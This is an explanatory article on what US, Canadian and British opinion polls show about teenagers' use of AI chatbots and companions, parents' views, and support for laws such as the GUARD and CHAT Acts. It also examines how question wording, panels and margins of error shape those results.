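# What opinion polls say about regulating AI chatbots to protect children

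## AI chatbots, children and how opinion about them is measured

An AI chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that holds conversations with its users. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. On Character.AI, for example, users talk with fictional characters, many of them created by other users. Since 2024, American pollsters, research centres and advocacy groups have asked teenagers, parents and voters how children use these programs and what the law should do about them. The results often seem to conflict, in large part because pollsters define companions differently, offer respondents different answers to choose from and find respondents in different ways.

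Chatbots are hard to separate from companions because a teenager can confide in a program sold for homework. Two Senate bills define companions differently. The Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act, U.S. Senate bill *S. 2714* (2025), defines a companion as a system whose primary purpose is to simulate friendship, therapy or other emotional interaction, which would probably exclude ChatGPT. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), or GUARD Act, defines a companion by its behaviour. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must also either (a) show persistent affection or take part in exchanges where the user discloses emotions, or (b) keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. ChatGPT could arguably meet that test when a teenager tells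 it about a breakup.

A poll respondent who reads the words "AI companion" has neither text at hand. Unless the pollster supplies a definition, respondents supply their own.

### Why children's use became a political question

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, killed himself on February 28, 2024, after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and contributed to his death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan it.

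In the same month, Reuters reported on internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Under one rule, it was "acceptable to describe a child in terms that evidence their attractiveness". Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed such passages. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

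The public learned of these events partly through groups that wanted new laws. The Institute for Family Studies, in *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, recounted both deaths and the Reuters report before presenting its own poll. It stated as fact his parents' allegation that ChatGPT "conspired" with Raine. Dates also matter when comparing polls, because people surveyed in spring 2025 answered before the Raine lawsuit and the Reuters story, while those surveyed that autumn may have heard of both.

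### The rules under discussion

The most restrictive proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in October 2025. The 2026 U.S. Senate text would require companies to bar everyone under 18 from AI companions, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. Minors could still use other chatbots, which would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human and could not pose as therapists, doctors or other licensed professionals. Separate criminal provisions would fine anyone who knowingly or recklessly offers a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or urges them to suicide or violence. A poll question about banning "chatbots" for minors therefore describes a much broader ban than the one in this bill.

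To enforce its ban, the GUARD Act also requires companies to verify each user's age instead of accepting a typed birth date. Companies could rely on a government-issued identity document, or on age information from a bank, app store or operating system that had itself checked such a document. On the day the law took effect, they would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Adults would therefore have to prove their age too, which a survey question about protecting children can easily leave out.

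Requiring parental consent is a milder rule. The original CHAT Act, led by Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, would have let a minor use a companion chatbot if a parent registered the account, according to his office in *Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content* (2025). The company would have had to alert the parent whenever the child mentioned suicide or self-harm, and remind users every hour that they were not talking to a human. In July 2026, Husted and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a revised bill, CHAT Act 2.0. It sorts chatbots into educational, companion and health tiers with different safeguards, and exempts customer service and video-game bots, according to Husted's office in *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026). Another bill, which Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in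 April 2026, would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications.

A right to sue would let families take a company to court themselves. The GUARD Act contains no such right and leaves enforcement to the federal and state attorneys general. Hawley has pursued the idea in other bills. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin want to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. A second Hawley–Durbin bill would stop companies from forcing cases of online harm to minors into private arbitration.

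Design duties tell companies how to build the product. New York has gone furthest. The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026 lists a dozen "unsafe" features that companion chatbots may not use with anyone under 18. They include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins. Companies must also check ages by several methods, at least one of which does not depend on government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

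### Where the bills and laws stand in late 2026

States other than New York have also acted. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law in September 2026 that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. In October eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had hurt children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots as of August 2026. Most of those bills may never pass. The count comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes blanket bans and warns of a patchwork of state rules.

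Congress has moved bills through committees but little further. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, as Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* that civil liberties and privacy groups objected to the bill's wording as too broad. In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a different package. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that it would require AI companies to offer "family accounts", through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots. The House had passed its own version in June, without the duty to "exercise reasonable care" that senators wanted. By mid-November neither the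 GUARD Act nor the CHAT Act had become law. Senators were looking to use the annual defence bill to pass legislation, but the measure they had placed in it was the Hawley–Durbin expansion of the right to sue.

The states' freedom to regulate AI is in dispute. In June 2026 the White House offered to support federal child-safety and age-verification rules in exchange for preemption, a federal law or rule that blocks states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Three months later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. The GUARD Act, however, would leave in place any state law at least as protective as itself.

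In one of the best-known poll questions on the subject, the Institute for Family Studies asked voters which should be the higher priority for Congress, preventing states from passing AI laws that could burden companies or passing guardrails to protect children. Respondents had to pick one. The White House later proposed doing both together, so their answers cannot show what voters would think of that package.

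### Who runs the polls

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organisation in Washington, surveys adults and teenagers and takes no position on legislation. YouGov, a commercial company, publishes its own surveys and also runs them for paying clients, so someone else may have commissioned a poll that carries its name. YouGov ran a poll of 2,000 voting-age respondents for the Institute for Family Studies, which favours stronger safeguards and called the results "a mandate".

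Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, both polls the public and campaigns for legislation. Its survey of 13- to 17-year-olds is among the most prominent on AI companions. Common Sense Media ended the press release presenting the findings, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), by saying that it was backing legislation to ban these products for minors. Its founder, James Steyer, later praised New York's law as the strongest of its kind in the country. Count on Mothers, a smaller group that surveys American mothers, endorsed the CHAT Act in an announcement from Senator Husted's office, citing its own research as evidence of support. Groups mainly concerned with catastrophic risk (the possibility that AI causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or human extinction) also commission polls.

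An advocate's numbers can still be accurate. A sponsor chooses the topics, words the questions and decides which results to headline, and readers can check much of this when the sponsor publishes its questionnaire, as the Institute for Family Studies did. Pollsters with no cause to promote also choose which results to report. When YouGov (2025) published a survey on artificial intelligence that August, it noted that it had left 63 questions unreported.

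The answer options in a poll matter as much as the question. For three of its four questions, the Institute for Family Studies offered "strongly agree", "somewhat agree", "somewhat disagree" and "strongly disagree". This format, called a forced choice, gives respondents no "not sure" option. Between two and four of the 2,000 respondents gave no opinion on each question, and the institute dropped them from the analysis. YouGov's August survey did offer "not sure". Six percent chose it when asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative, and 20 percent when asked how well AI now creates software compared with professionals. People may well have firmer views about sexual chatbots than about software, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two surveys. But a forced choice will count some people with no real opinion as supporters or opponents.

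### Panels, parents and the margin of error

Most of these surveys use panels, which are standing groups of people who answer questionnaires online. The organiser of a probability-based panel recruits people at random, typically by writing to a random sample of home addresses, so that nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. Pew uses such panels. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who signed up for surveys, and the pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. For example, if young men make up a smaller share of the sample than of the country, each young man's answer counts for more.

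For the August survey, YouGov drew 1,122 adult citizens from its opt-in panel and weighted them by gender, age, race, education, party identification, voter registration and past voting. The weights ran from 0.052 to 6.269, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 120 times as much as the least. This kind of weighting corrects only for the listed characteristics. People who volunteer for online surveys may also differ from other people in how comfortable they are with technology, which could affect their answers about chatbots.

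Polling teenagers takes an extra step because survey panels consist mostly of adults. A pollster usually finds panel members who have a child of the right age, asks the parent for permission and then invites the teenager, who must also agree. Parents who refuse may be stricter than those who accept, or may know less about what their children do online, and either difference would bias the sample. A 14-year-old who answers on a family computer with a parent nearby may also be reluctant to report a romantic conversation with a chatbot. A well-recruited panel gives the pollster a random sample of parents to start from, but it does not remove these problems.

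The margin of error is the range of chance variation around a result due to sampling. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result *p*, the usual formula is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The factor 1.96 makes the margin wide enough that about 19 in 20 samples would give a result within that margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000, it is 3.1 percentage points, the "plus or minus 3" familiar from news reports.

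Weighting widens it, because a sample in which some people count for much more than others carries less information than its size suggests. For 1,122 people the simple formula gives 2.9 points, yet YouGov reports 3.9. The difference follows from the spread of the weights, which have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.891. A standard approximation multiplies the simple margin by the square root of one plus the square of that standard deviation:

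$$2.9 \times \sqrt{1 + 0.891^2} \approx 2.9 \times 1.34 \approx 3.9$$

After weighting, the 1,122 respondents give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 625 people. Margins are wider for subgroups. About 285 respondents were aged 18 to 29, and if their weights varied as much as everyone else's, the margin for that group would be nearly 8 points. Comparing two polls combines the uncertainty of both, so the results of two surveys with margins of 3.9 points would have to differ by about 5.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

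The formula assumes random selection. For an opt-in panel, the published margin therefore also assumes that weighting has made the volunteers resemble everyone else. For any panel, the margin excludes errors caused by question wording, which are often the larger concern in polls about children and chatbots. When 90 percent of 2,000 people agree with a proposal, the margin is below 2 points even with weights as uneven as YouGov's. Chance is therefore very unlikely to have produced the majority, but a different question might have produced a smaller one.

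## Surveys of teenagers and parents on companion use and worry

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reported that 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, the best-known figure on the subject. It also found that 52 percent used one at least a few times a month, including 13 percent who did so daily. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media between April 30 and May 14, 2025. It drew 719 of them from its probability-based panel, and a commercial firm supplied the other 341 from an opt-in panel.

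The teenagers first read a definition that compared companions to "digital friends or characters" that are available to chat at any time, with conversations that "feel personal and meaningful". Its examples were chatting about one's day, talking through feelings, customising a digital companion and role-playing with fictional characters. It named Character.AI and Replika, and said ChatGPT or Claude could count if the teenager used them as companions. It excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that just answer questions.

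When asked how they used or viewed companions, 46 percent of all the teenagers chose "as a tool or program". A third chose at least one social use: practising conversation (18 percent), emotional or mental health support (12 percent), role-play (12 percent), friendship (9 percent), or romantic or flirtatious interaction (8 percent). The most common reasons users gave for using companions were entertainment and curiosity.

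NORC asked only the 758 teenagers who had used a companion some of its questions. Thirty-three percent of them had talked to a companion instead of a real person about something important or serious, though about half of those had done so only once or twice. Thirty-four percent had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Twenty-four percent had shared personal or private information, which could be anything from secrets to their real name. As percentages of all teenagers surveyed, these shares are about 24, 24 and 17 percent.

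All respondents were asked about satisfaction, including the 28 percent who had never used a companion. Ten percent rated conversations with companions more satisfying than those with real-life friends, 21 percent rated them about the same and 67 percent less satisfying. The widely reported "one-third" combines the first two groups, and some of those answers may be guesses. Klein (2025) overstated the finding in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, reporting in Education Week that about one in three companion users found their time with the technology more satisfying than time with friends.

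In the survey, 80 percent of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6 percent spent more time with companions. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, described a generation "replacing human connection with machines" in its press release, but these figures give that claim little support. Robb and Mann concluded that most teenagers approach companions pragmatically, although they still recommended that nobody under 18 use them.

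### Why Pew's figures are so much lower

Pew surveyed teenagers a few months later and published results that seem very different. Its contractor, Ipsos, used a probability-based panel to question 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, between September 25 and October 9, 2025. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 64 percent of teenagers used chatbots. Sixteen percent had used them for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. Far more had used them to search for information (57 percent), for schoolwork (54 percent) or for fun (47 percent).

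Sampling error cannot explain a gap of more than 50 points. The margins of error are 4.2 points for the Common Sense survey and 3.3 for Pew's, which combine to

$$\sqrt{4.2^2 + 3.3^2} \approx 5.3 \text{ points}$$

The inclusion of opt-in volunteers cannot explain it either. Even if all 341 of them had used a companion, at least 417 of the 719 teenagers from the random panel must have used one too, or 58 percent before weighting.

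Some of the 72 percent were probably counting ordinary chatbot use. The figure is 8 points higher than Pew Research Center's figure for chatbots of every kind, yet companion use is only one form of chatbot use and should be rarer. Pew's question even named Character.AI, alongside ChatGPT and Copilot. Some of the difference may come from wording, since Pew asked teenagers whether they "ever use" a chatbot, and one who had tried a chatbot once and given up could reasonably answer no.

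Michael Robb, who heads research at Common Sense Media and co-wrote the report, also wondered in comments to Klein whether some teenagers had confused companions with general chatbots despite the definition. He called the result "eyepopping" and said that even if the number was a bit inflated, it was "likely still a lot of kids". The report lists this problem among its limitations, with ChatGPT for homework as the example.

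The surveys would have produced different figures even if nobody had been confused. The Common Sense definition of companion use covers a teenager who asks ChatGPT for another view of a quarrel and one who jokes with a cartoon character on Character.AI. In Pew's survey, the teenager who jokes with the character might report only using a chatbot for fun. Pew did not ask about companions as a category, so its figures of 12 and 16 percent do not estimate companion use, and they probably miss much of the role-play.

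In response to nearly the same question, 12 percent of teenagers in each survey reported using AI for emotional support. This match makes 12 percent the better estimate of how many were turning to a chatbot for comfort in 2025. The 72 percent figure is a rough and probably inflated estimate of how many had ever tried something like an AI companion. Both figures depend on what teenagers were willing to report.

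The percentages also depend on whether they cover all teenagers or only those who use chatbots. Pew asked only chatbot users about particular uses, then counted everyone else as not having done these things. Among the 894 chatbot users, 25 percent had used one for casual conversation and 18 percent for emotional support. The emotional support figure falls to 12 percent among all teenagers surveyed, and a journalist could accurately quote either number.

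Questions about romance produce a similar spread. Eight percent of teenagers in the Common Sense survey used companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions. Landymore, writing for Futurism, reported a figure of 19 percent from a survey of 1,000 high school students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. That figure covers students who said that they *or a friend* had used AI to have a romantic relationship, so several respondents could be describing the same person. Suppose 4 percent of students have had such a relationship, and each respondent knows about four friends. If these students are scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one among five people is

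$$1 - 0.96^5 \approx 0.18$$

A true rate of about 4 percent could therefore produce a headline of nearly one in five.

### Changes since 2024

Common Sense Media had asked about personal uses of AI a year earlier, without using the word "companion". *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2024 Ipsos survey of 1,045 teenagers aged 13 to 18, each surveyed with a parent. Seventy percent of the teenagers had used some form of generative AI, and 51 percent had used a chatbot or text generator. Among the generative AI users, 18 percent had sought advice on a personal issue (about 13 percent of all the teenagers), and 15 percent had used AI to keep them company (about 11 percent of all the teenagers).

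The newest survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), has a much higher figure. The polling firm SSRS conducted it for Common Sense Media in March 2026, questioning 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 from a probability-based panel. Eighty-six percent used AI in some form and 67 percent had used chatbots. Of those who used AI, 37 percent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it and 40 percent had practised conversations or social skills. The table converts the 2024 and 2026 results into shares of everyone surveyed.

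| Survey | Ages | Use reported | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madden and colleagues, spring 2024 | 13–18 | Advice on a personal issue | about 13% |
| Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | 13–17 | Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, spring 2026 | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | about 32% |

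The first three rows suggest that emotional use barely changed while chatbots were spreading. The figure in the last row, from six months later, is nearly three times as high, but it is not directly comparable because discussing a personal problem is a broader description than getting emotional support. SSRS also asked how often children did this, and 14 of the 37 percentage points come from those who did it less than once a month. Someone who had done it once might answer no to Pew's yes-or-no question but choose the lowest frequency in the SSRS survey. Some of the increase may still be real, particularly among older teenagers. Nearly half of the AI users aged 16 and 17 had discussed feelings or problems with AI.

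The 2026 survey cannot be used to update the 72 percent figure, because its definition of AI covered chatbots, search summaries, image generators and writing assistants but did not mention companions. It suggests that few children prefer AI to people. When SSRS asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56 percent chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14 percent chose the chatbot. Common Sense Media cautioned that a single survey cannot show whether AI makes children lonelier or lonely children use more AI.

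Seventeen percent of the chatbot users had seen a chatbot say or show something that they felt "wasn't okay" or wasn't meant for their age. A third of them told a trusted adult the last time it happened. That 17 percent is half the 34 percent who reported discomfort in 2025, but the difference doesn't show that chatbots became safer. A reply can make a teenager uncomfortable without being unsuitable for their age, and the 2026 sample included younger children and people who used chatbots only for homework.

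### How much parents know

Parents tend to underestimate their children's use. In 2024, Madden and colleagues found that only 37 percent of parents whose teenager had used generative AI knew about it. Another 39 percent were unsure, and 23 percent thought the teenager had not used it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 51 percent of all parents said their teenager used chatbots and 28 percent were not sure, while 64 percent of teenagers said they used them. The increase from 37 to 51 percent does not show that parents became more aware, because the 2024 figure leaves out parents whose teenagers had not used AI.

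Many parents have not talked with their children about AI. Forty-nine percent of parents surveyed in 2024 had not discussed generative AI with their teenager, and 42 percent of parents in Pew's survey had never talked with theirs about chatbots. In 2026, 44 percent of children surveyed said no parent had talked with them about using AI safely.

The gap between parents' and children's reports looks widest for younger children. McClain, Sidoti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,054 parents of children aged 12 and under in May 2025 for *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*. The share who said their child used chatbots was 3 percent for ages 5 to 7, 7 percent for ages 8 to 10, and 15 percent for ages 11 and 12. Ten months later, 58 percent of the 9- to 12-year-olds in the Common Sense survey said they had used one. Use probably grew in between, and the children were reporting whether they had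 ever tried a chatbot, so parents' ignorance explains only part of the difference. Still, some parents who answer poll questions about children and chatbots will wrongly assume that their own child does not use them.

### What parents would accept, and what worries them

Parents' objections depend heavily on what the chatbot is for. In Pew's survey, 79 percent would be okay with their teenager using one to search for information, 58 percent with using it for schoolwork, and 28 percent with using it for casual conversation. Emotional support or advice was the only one of the eight uses that a majority rejected, with 58 percent against it, 18 percent okay with it, and 20 percent unsure.

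The lowest-income parents were the most accepting of teenagers using chatbots for emotional support. Thirty percent of those with household incomes under $30,000 would allow it, compared with 16 percent of those earning $30,000 to $74,999 and 18 percent of those earning more. They were less accepting of some other uses, such as searching for information, which 67 percent would allow, compared with 70 percent of the middle group and 83 percent of the highest-income group. They were also less likely than the highest-income group to have talked with their teenager about chatbots.

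Responses also differed by race. Twenty-seven percent of Black parents would accept emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 18 percent of Hispanic and 17 percent of White parents. Among teenagers, 21 percent of Black, 13 percent of Hispanic and 8 percent of White respondents had used a chatbot this way. Madden and colleagues found a similar difference between Black and White teenagers in 2024. Cheap or private help may matter more to some families than to others, but these surveys do not test that explanation.

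Pew asked parents "Would you be okay with your teen using" chatbots for each purpose, which measures permission rather than worry. A parent may forbid a use without thinking it likely to happen, or reluctantly allow it and still worry.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reported that 52 percent of parents worried about their children developing a friendship with an AI, and 69 percent about a romantic relationship. The gap suggests that parents' answers to a general question about "companions" will depend on which kind they picture. The figures combine all five countries, so they shouldn't be taken as a measure of American opinion. The survey also predates the news of Adam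 Raine's death, and Trippenbach and colleagues thought worry might have risen since.

Parents also have worries about AI that go beyond companions. In a survey of parents and children aged 12 to 17 that Common Sense Media (2026) published in March, 84 percent of parents worried about AI misusing children's data and 70 percent about its effect on creativity. More than half worried that AI would make it harder for their children to find jobs. In the European Union, at least 84 percent of parents were concerned about each risk that Common Sense Media (2026) asked about, including inaccurate information and impersonation. These results show that parents are uneasy, but because concern was so high for every risk, they reveal little about what troubles parents most.

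Parents are nevertheless more open to children's use of AI than other adults are. In spring 2026, YouGov asked American adults whether it was a good or bad idea for parents to let their children use AI tools. Thirty percent of parents with children under 18 called it a good idea, compared with 13 percent of other adults. Forty-two percent of the parents and 58 percent of the others called it a bad idea. The overall results imply that only about 200 of the roughly 1,100 respondents were parents of minors. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap in approval if the weights varied as much as in YouGov's August 2025 survey. Chance could plausibly explain the gap between fathers (37 percent) and mothers (24 percent), because the survey included only about 100 of each.

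This result is compatible with Pew's. Respondents may have thought of homework and web searches when asked about "AI tools", and most parents accept those uses. YouGov did not ask about companions or emotional support. Parents of minors are also younger than other adults on average and may know the technology better. In the same pair of surveys, 39 percent of these parents had used AI for advice on a personal matter, compared with 25 percent of all adults. Most American adults are not raising a minor, so polls of the whole public mainly reflect the views of this more disapproving group.

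## Polls on restricting minors' access to chatbots

In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 55 percent of all adults called letting children use AI tools a bad idea, 16 percent called it a good idea and 29 percent were not sure. Someone who disapproves might still want to leave the decision to parents rather than have a law against it. Other pollsters asked directly about legal restrictions, from a ban on chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors to a ban on all chatbots for children under 16.

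### From sexual chatbots to all chatbots

Support was highest for the narrowest ban, on chatbots that engage in sexual conversations with minors. In the Institute for Family Studies' 2025 poll, about nine in ten respondents agreed that technology companies should be "PROHIBITED" (capitalized in the question) from deploying such chatbots, including 96 percent of Donald Trump voters and 93 percent of Kamala Harris voters. Ninety percent agreed that families should be able to sue an AI company if its products contributed to harms to their child such as suicide or sexual exploitation. The same share wanted AI companies to have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do.

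The institute's poll did not let people answer "don't know", but that probably added only a few points to its result. When YouGov offered that option in April 2026, 92 percent still said AI tools should not be allowed to generate sexually explicit content of children. Eighty-six percent would not allow the tools to encourage self-harm or give instructions for it, and 4 percent would. Few respondents defended this kind of output, though neither question was about sexual conversations with a child.

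Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, asked about a somewhat broader ban. It surveyed more than 2,000 registered voters between February 13 and 15, 2025, before the Raine lawsuit and the Reuters story about Meta. MacKenzie's *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds* reports that 82 percent agreed that under-16s should be prohibited from accessing chatbots "designed to form romantic or erotic relationships", and 68 percent strongly agreed. Sixty-one percent thought it unacceptable for companies to offer such chatbots to users in general, so at least 21 percent supported the ban for under-16s without calling the general offer unacceptable.

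Of these questions, this one comes closest to the GUARD Act's ban on companions. But the bill also covers 16- and 17-year-olds and non-romantic companions, so a voter could agree with the poll question and still oppose the bill.

Requiring a parent's permission affects every chatbot but leaves the choice to families. The National Parents Union, a network of parent organisations, commissioned the polling firm Echelon Insights to survey 1,511 parents of public school students. The union's *NPU POLL* (2026) reported in March that 79 percent thought minors should need permission to use any chatbot. Support was higher for narrower rules: 86 percent wanted pop-up warnings before sensitive content, 85 percent wanted alerts to parents when a child asks about harmful or illegal behaviour, and 84 percent wanted a legal right to limit the topics a chatbot discusses with their child.

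The broadest question about a ban comes from Canada. The polling firm Leger surveyed 1,848 adults from its online panel between May 1 and 4, 2026. Leger's *Most Canadians Want Kids Under 16 Off Social Media and AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 69 percent supported banning AI chatbots for children under 16, including 41 percent who strongly supported it. Leger gave ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot as examples of chatbots, so respondents may have been thinking of the programs children use for homework. When asked the right minimum age for using chatbots independently, 26 percent chose 16, 40 percent chose 17 or older, and 6 percent wanted no age limit.

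| Measure | Poll | Respondents | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors | Institute for Family Studies, 2025 | 2,000 voting-age Americans | about 90% |
| Ban on romantic or erotic chatbots for under-16s | MacKenzie, February 2025 | over 2,000 US registered voters | 82% |
| Parental permission for any chatbot | National Parents Union, March 2026 | 1,511 US parents | 79% |
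| Ban on all chatbots for under-16s | Leger, May 2026 | 1,848 Canadian adults | 69% |

### Whether support falls as the measure widens

Support is about 20 points lower at the bottom of the table than at the top. But the polls also differ in country, year, kind of respondent and answer options, so the table alone cannot show that broader restrictions cause the drop. Local events may also affect support. Shortly before the Canadian poll, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had raised questions about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

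Comparing answers from the same people is safer. In the National Parents Union survey, support for requiring parental permission for all use was only 7 points lower than support for warnings about sensitive content. The British government commissioned a larger survey, *Children's Wellbeing Online*, from the research firm Savanta, which questioned 5,010 parents and 9,017 young people aged 10 to 21 between March and May 2026. Among the parents, 85 percent agreed that chatbots should have restricted access to certain features, and almost as many, 84 percent, agreed that they should have minimum age requirements. However, the second question named no age, so parents who want a limit of 13 and parents who want a limit of 18 could both agree.

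One American result looks much lower than the others. In February 2026, Common Sense Media's *Adults Overwhelmingly Believe Children Need Age-Based Online Protections* (2026) reported that just over half of adults supported age verification for AI, including AI companions, while more than six in ten supported it for social media and online games. Supreet Mann, a lead researcher on the survey, told Vilcarino (2026), in *'Not Meant for Children'*, that respondents had indicated which online services should require age checks. Picking services takes more initiative than agreeing with a proposal, and support can be much lower when people choose from a list. In Savanta's survey, 85 percent of parents agreed with restricting "certain features" of chatbots, but no more than 48 percent chose any single feature from the list that followed.

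Polls on social media offer a rough way to correct for this. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 9,750 adults whether they would support or oppose social media companies requiring people to verify their age, and 78 percent were in favour. That is about 15 points above the Common Sense figure for social media. If question format had the same effect for AI, about two-thirds of adults would favour age checks for chatbots when asked whether they support or oppose them. The low figure for AI is therefore weak evidence that Americans reject such checks.

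### Bans on social media for comparison

Pollsters have asked about social media bans more often than about restricting chatbots, and with better samples. Pew surveyed a probability-based panel from May 26 to June 1, 2026, and found that 56 percent supported banning social media for under-16s, 21 percent opposed it and 23 percent were not sure (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026, *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16*).

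In December 2025, a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, found 64 percent in favour of the same kind of ban and 35 percent against. Almost nobody was undecided, which suggests that the pollsters did not offer "not sure" as an answer. Support was 8 points higher than in Pew's results, and opposition was 14 points higher. The two samples differ, but the comparison suggests that pressing undecided people for an answer can increase support while increasing opposition even more.

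Among Canadians, 70 percent supported a ban for social media and 69 percent supported one for chatbots. If Americans also treat the two technologies alike, a little over half of American adults would support a ban on all chatbots for under-16s in a survey that offered "not sure" as an answer. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the 55 percent who told YouGov that letting children use AI tools was a bad idea.

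Parents may distinguish between social media and chatbots more than other adults do. In Pew's survey, 65 percent of parents of minors supported the social media ban, compared with 52 percent of other adults. In YouGov's survey, however, American parents were more permissive about AI than other adults, and the Canadian poll suggests the same. Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids*, a Canadian Press report, says that 27 percent of people with children under 16 opposed age restrictions, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The Canadian parents were also more worried about losing useful tools.

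### What young people think

Savanta also put its chatbot questions to young people, but only those aged 16 to 21. Eighty-three percent agreed with minimum age requirements and 90 percent with restrictions on certain features. Fifty-two percent named a chatbot acting like a boyfriend or girlfriend as a risky feature. An age limit of 16 would not affect most of these respondents, and many were adults.

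The 16- to 21-year-olds cannot speak for younger teenagers, as the answers on social media show. Forty percent of them supported a full social media ban for under-16s, compared with 29 percent of the whole sample aged 10 to 21. Given the sizes of the age groups, roughly one in six of those aged 10 to 15 must have supported it. The most popular position overall, at 48 percent, was to allow under-16s on some platforms but not others. In the United States, earlier Pew research cited by Gottfried and Anderson found a similar split between generations, with 81 percent of adults but only 46 percent of teenagers favouring parental consent for minors to use social media.

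Savanta and its partners also met more than 200 people aged 10 to 18 at seven events around the United Kingdom. According to Savanta's *Children's wellbeing online* (2026), a summary for young readers, most participants opposed an outright social media ban. They expected children to get around it by lying about their age or having a parent log in for them, and they thought it unfair to take away a place where they kept up with friends. On AI, they most consistently called for compulsory labels on AI-generated content, which none of the adult polls above covered.

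In the United States, Common Sense Media found in March 2026 that three in four children aged 12 to 17 supported government oversight of AI, the same share as among parents. "Oversight" could mean anything from safety tests to a ban, so this result is weak evidence of whether teenagers would accept losing access to chatbots.

### How wording changes answers about state laws

Question wording matters most when people have not thought much about an issue, such as federal preemption of state laws. The Institute for Family Studies asked whether Congress should prioritize blocking state laws, which it described as ones that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth", or setting guardrails to protect children from harms "such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". Ninety percent of respondents chose the guardrails, as did 89 percent of Trump voters.

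In spring 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 adults about preemption without mentioning children or companies. Thirty-one percent supported the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 40 percent opposed it and 30 percent were not sure. Even if everyone who was unsure had opposed it, opposition would have reached only about 70 percent. The 90 percent figure therefore measures how many people rank protecting children from suicide and exploitation above preemption, a policy many of them had no view on, rather than how many oppose preemption itself.

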